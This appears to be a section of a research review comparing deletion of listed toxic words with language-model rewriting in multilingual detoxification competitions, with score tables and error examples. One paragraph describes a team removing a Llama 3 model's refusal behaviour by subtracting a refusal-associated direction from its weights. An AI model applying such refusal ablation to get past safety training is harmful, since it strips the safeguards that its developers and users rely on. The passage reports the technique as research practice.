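The most useful comparison is between Delete and VitalyProtasov, an mT0 rewriting system, because both changed the meaning of about 12% of the texts. The net share of votes for "less toxic" was 79% for VitalyProtasov, nearly twice Delete's 41%. For someone who needs to remove toxicity, this is a stronger argument for rewriting than the raw meaning scores.

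### Rewriters that lost more than Delete

Rewriting with a language model doesn't always keep more meaning than deletion. Five teams used Llama 3 models for Russian in 2024, and their meaning scores were 0.85, 0.69, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.49. Delete, which removes words found on a list of toxic words, scored 0.75, higher than four of the five. SomethingAwful had the highest score of the five teams and Iron Autobots the lowest, though both used a few-shot prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model.

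SomethingAwful had also altered its model. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests that involve offensive text, which makes it harder to use them to edit such text. The team found a direction in the model's internal representations associated with refusing and subtracted it from the weights. It then gave the model ten examples of detoxification. Either change, or differences in the teams' prompts, could account for some of the gap between the two teams.

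Masking toxic words and having a model fill the gaps also lost more meaning than deleting them. Team Linguistic_Hygienist tried this in seven languages. In Spanish, its meaning score was 0.280, against 0.830 for Delete, and in Ukrainian it was 0.540 against 0.870. It also scored below Delete in Hindi, Arabic, German and Amharic, though by only one or two points in the last three. The replacements made the texts less toxic than deletion did, but they often changed the message.

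Translation caused even greater losses. The organisers' backtranslation baseline translates a text into English, detoxifies it with BART and translates the result back. In English, where it needs no translation, it kept the meaning of 82% of the texts. The average in the other eight languages was 46%, and in Russian and Ukrainian it was 23%. Another team scored 0.770 in Russian using a model fine-tuned for the language, with no translation step. Translating twice therefore probably caused most of the damage in Russian.

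The largest gap in the 2025 results is in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Dementieva and colleagues' language-model judge scored OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.293 for meaning and Delete at 0.987. The same judge scored o3-mini at 0.995 in English, so the low score was evidently due to the language rather than a general tendency to rewrite too freely.

Delete's Tatar score should count for less, as usual, because Delete can't have improved most of the texts. Its toxicity score from the judge was 0.648, and unchanged text gets 0.5. The judge may also favour overlapping words, but it gave the human references 0.852 and a fine-tuned mT0 model 0.945, so it often scored rewritten Tatar text highly. Any such bias is unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.293.

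### Losses that readers can't see

Critics of rewriting can argue that readers can see the gap a deletion leaves but can't tell from a fluent sentence that something is missing. The human scores from 2024 allow a rough test of this. If raters thought that 37 of 100 texts had changed in meaning but only 12 had become less fluent, then at least 25 had changed in meaning without becoming less fluent. The same subtraction gives a minimum for other systems.

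| Outputs, per 100 texts | Meaning changed | Less fluent | Changed but no less fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, English | 37 | 12 | at least 25 |
| Delete, Russian | 25 | 12 | at least 13 |
| Iron Autobots, Russian | 51 | 5 | at least 46 |
| Backtranslation, Ukrainian | 77 | 0 | 77 |
| ZhongyuLuo, German | 99 | 1 | at least 98 |

The counts are approximate because the organisers weighted the raters' answers, and the fluency rule was lenient. Even so, when the weak rewriters lost meaning, they rarely lost fluency. Nearly all of team ZhongyuLuo's German outputs read as well as the originals but meant something else. Deletion's losses of meaning came with reduced fluency more often, but most of its English outputs that lost meaning were still at least as fluent as the originals.

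Rewriters can also introduce a new message, which deletion does only by accident. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists errors made by the system it describes. The system shortened "You're a bitch and you know it" to "You know it", which is grammatical but omits what the person knows. Delete would presumably return "You're a and you know it", and a reader can tell that an insult is missing. The system also turned an obscene insult against New Zealanders into the claim that they "need to get a mention".

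Even rewrites that researchers count as successes can change the claim. Lai-Lopez and colleagues approve of replacing "You're an idiot" with "You're wrong". This is civil and keeps the disagreement, but it shifts the criticism from the person's intelligence to what they said. Whether the rewrite is faithful depends on whether the insult was a serious judgement or just a rude way to disagree, which is rarely clear from a single sentence.

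Dang and D'Elia read 150 of their system's outputs in each of fifteen languages. In one Spanish post, the writer complains about "mi perra", who is evidently a dog, since she picks up her soft toy. "Perra" can also be an insult for a woman, and the system replaced "mi perra" with "mi novia" ("my girlfriend") but left the vulgar expression that followed. A reader who sees only the output would have no reason to suspect the post was about a dog.

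They also found that about 30% of the Amharic outputs they sampled were ungrammatical or had no clear meaning. In Hebrew, where much of the data is political argument, the system sometimes removed criticism that wasn't toxic. Removing criticism is the more worrying error for a moderation system, because users would notice nonsense but might miss the disappearance of a political objection.

### Word lists inside rewriting systems

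Several teams combined the two approaches, using a word list to mark what a model should change or to clean up what the model had missed.

Sushko's 2024 system applied deletion to its training data. Sushko first fine-tuned mT0-XL on human pairs, then used it to create artificial pairs by rewriting toxic texts that had no references. Sushko filtered the artificial pairs, edited them with an improved form of deletion, and trained a new model on both sets of pairs. Human raters gave the final system the best joint score in Arabic, where it kept the meaning of 99% of the texts and removed more toxicity than Delete. But its average joint score over nine languages (0.712) was slightly below that of VitalyProtasov's smaller mT0 model (0.723). The published scores don't separate the effect of deletion from that of the extra training data.

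The 2025 results allow closer comparisons, because some hybrids used the same base model as another entry. The table gives automatic joint scores.

| System | Use of toxic words | Nine languages: hybrid / comparison | Tatar: hybrid / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Toxinators 2000 | replaces listed words, alongside mT0 | not used | 0.617 / 0.580 |
| Pratham | filters words in combination with mT0 | 0.676 / 0.675 | 0.584 / 0.580 |
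| Gopal | masks them, then GPT-4o-mini rewrites | 0.611 / 0.636 | 0.516 / 0.452 |
| ylmmcl | tags them, then mT0 rewrites | 0.612 / 0.675 | 0.492 / 0.580 |

Gopal is compared with another team's GPT-4o-mini system, which used three examples and no masking, and the others are compared with the organisers' mT0 baseline. These are different programs, so the differences don't come only from the word lists.

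Replacing listed words had the clearest benefit. In Tatar, it gave the Toxinators team the best joint score of any entry, and the judge's meaning score fell only from 0.945 to 0.932. In Japanese, the joint score rose from 0.582 to 0.644, but fluency fell from 0.855 to 0.777. For Hinglish, the team used replacement without mT0 and scored 0.449, compared with 0.425 for Delete and 0.351 for mT0.

Masking helped GPT-4o-mini in Tatar but not overall. Gopal's system gave the model both the masked and the original sentence, so the model still had the hidden word. In Tatar, the judge's meaning score was 0.877, against 0.758 for the system without masks. In English, the meaning score was lower with masking (0.932 against 0.995), and so was fluency (0.743 against 0.904). Marking the words to change is probably more useful in languages where the model is worse at identifying insults.

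Tagging did not help in the one system built around it. Lai-Lopez and colleagues placed markers around every listed word, told mT0 to pay special attention to them, and had it rewrite the output again if a classifier still rated it toxic. In the official results, the system scored well below the mT0 model it was based on, in both the nine older languages and the six new ones. The team reports that the tags and repeated checks did improve detoxification over its own earlier versions.

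The checking step may be part of the cause. It tested only for toxicity, so a second rewrite could move further from the original without penalty. Sometimes the system's final output was "Please be kind", regardless of the input. The team had also trained the model further, partly on 600 artificial pairs made by inserting toxic words into template sentences, and this training could have made the model worse even without the tags.

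Dang and D'Elia likewise used Delete's matching rule to find toxic words, but gave them to a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model as annotations. They prompted the model with three similar examples and instructions to identify the toxic parts, work out what the sentence means, rewrite it and check the result. Their entry, as team ducanhhbtt, led the automatic ranking for the nine older languages (0.685), but they didn't test it without the annotations. They also generated three rewrites of each text and kept the one that scored best against the human reference. A moderation system would have no such reference, so the 0.685 overstates how well the method would do in use.

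### Deletion against newer models in Tatar

*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* tested whether newer commercial models had overtaken deletion. The researchers ran these models on the 600 Tatar texts from the 2025 competition and on 701 new ones. They scored the outputs with the competition's automatic measures and collected no human ratings.

| Method | Joint score, 2025 texts | Joint score, new texts |
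|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| mT0, then Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.642 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| mT0, then deletion | 0.616 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| mT0 (best prompt) | 0.580 | 0.537 |
| Deletion | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

Deletion scored higher than Claude and GPT-5 Chat on the competition texts, but lower than all four commercial models on the new texts, where it was just behind DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that commercial models still don't handle detoxification effectively and that deletion is a strong baseline. The claim about deletion is better supported than the claim about commercial models, since Gemini scored 0.06 to 0.07 higher than deletion on both sets.

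The measures also favour deletion. The classifier rated Claude's and GPT-5 Chat's outputs much less toxic than Delete's on both sets. They lost points mainly on similarity, where Delete scored about 0.90 on each set, GPT-5 Chat scored 0.73 and 0.81, and Claude scored 0.77 and 0.86. The researchers suggest that the models change more than they should because they know too little Tatar, especially slang. That would be consistent with the judge's poor score for o3-mini. But LaBSE similarity also fell when people rewrote English sentences faithfully, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference is lost meaning.

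The prompt may have encouraged some of the changes. Its instructions were to edit minimally and preserve the original meaning, but its first example rewrites a sentence meaning roughly "What a fool you are!" as "You're mistaken!". Lai-Lopez and colleagues counted this same shift, from insulting a person to correcting them, as a success.

The people who wrote the new references were told to change as little as possible, yet they marked 607 of the 701 edits as rewriting, only 60 as pure deletion, and 34 as both. Delete's good joint score therefore doesn't mean that it produced what a Tatar speaker would have written.

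Deletion was more clearly useful as a second step. Removing listed words from mT0's outputs raised the joint score above mT0's best result alone, by 0.036 on the competition texts and 0.061 on the new ones. Most of the gain came from lower toxicity, and similarity fell by only 0.006 and 0.022. mT0 had already reworded part of the text, so deletion had fewer words left to remove.

Tatoxa is a fine-tuned mT0 model that needs no word list. The researchers translated Russian pairs into Tatar, kept 38,380 after filtering, and trained three versions of the model on them. For each text, the system generates 180 candidates and picks one using a toxicity classifier and LaBSE similarity. These are two of the three measures in the joint score, so some of Tatoxa's lead must come from choosing candidates that do well on those measures.
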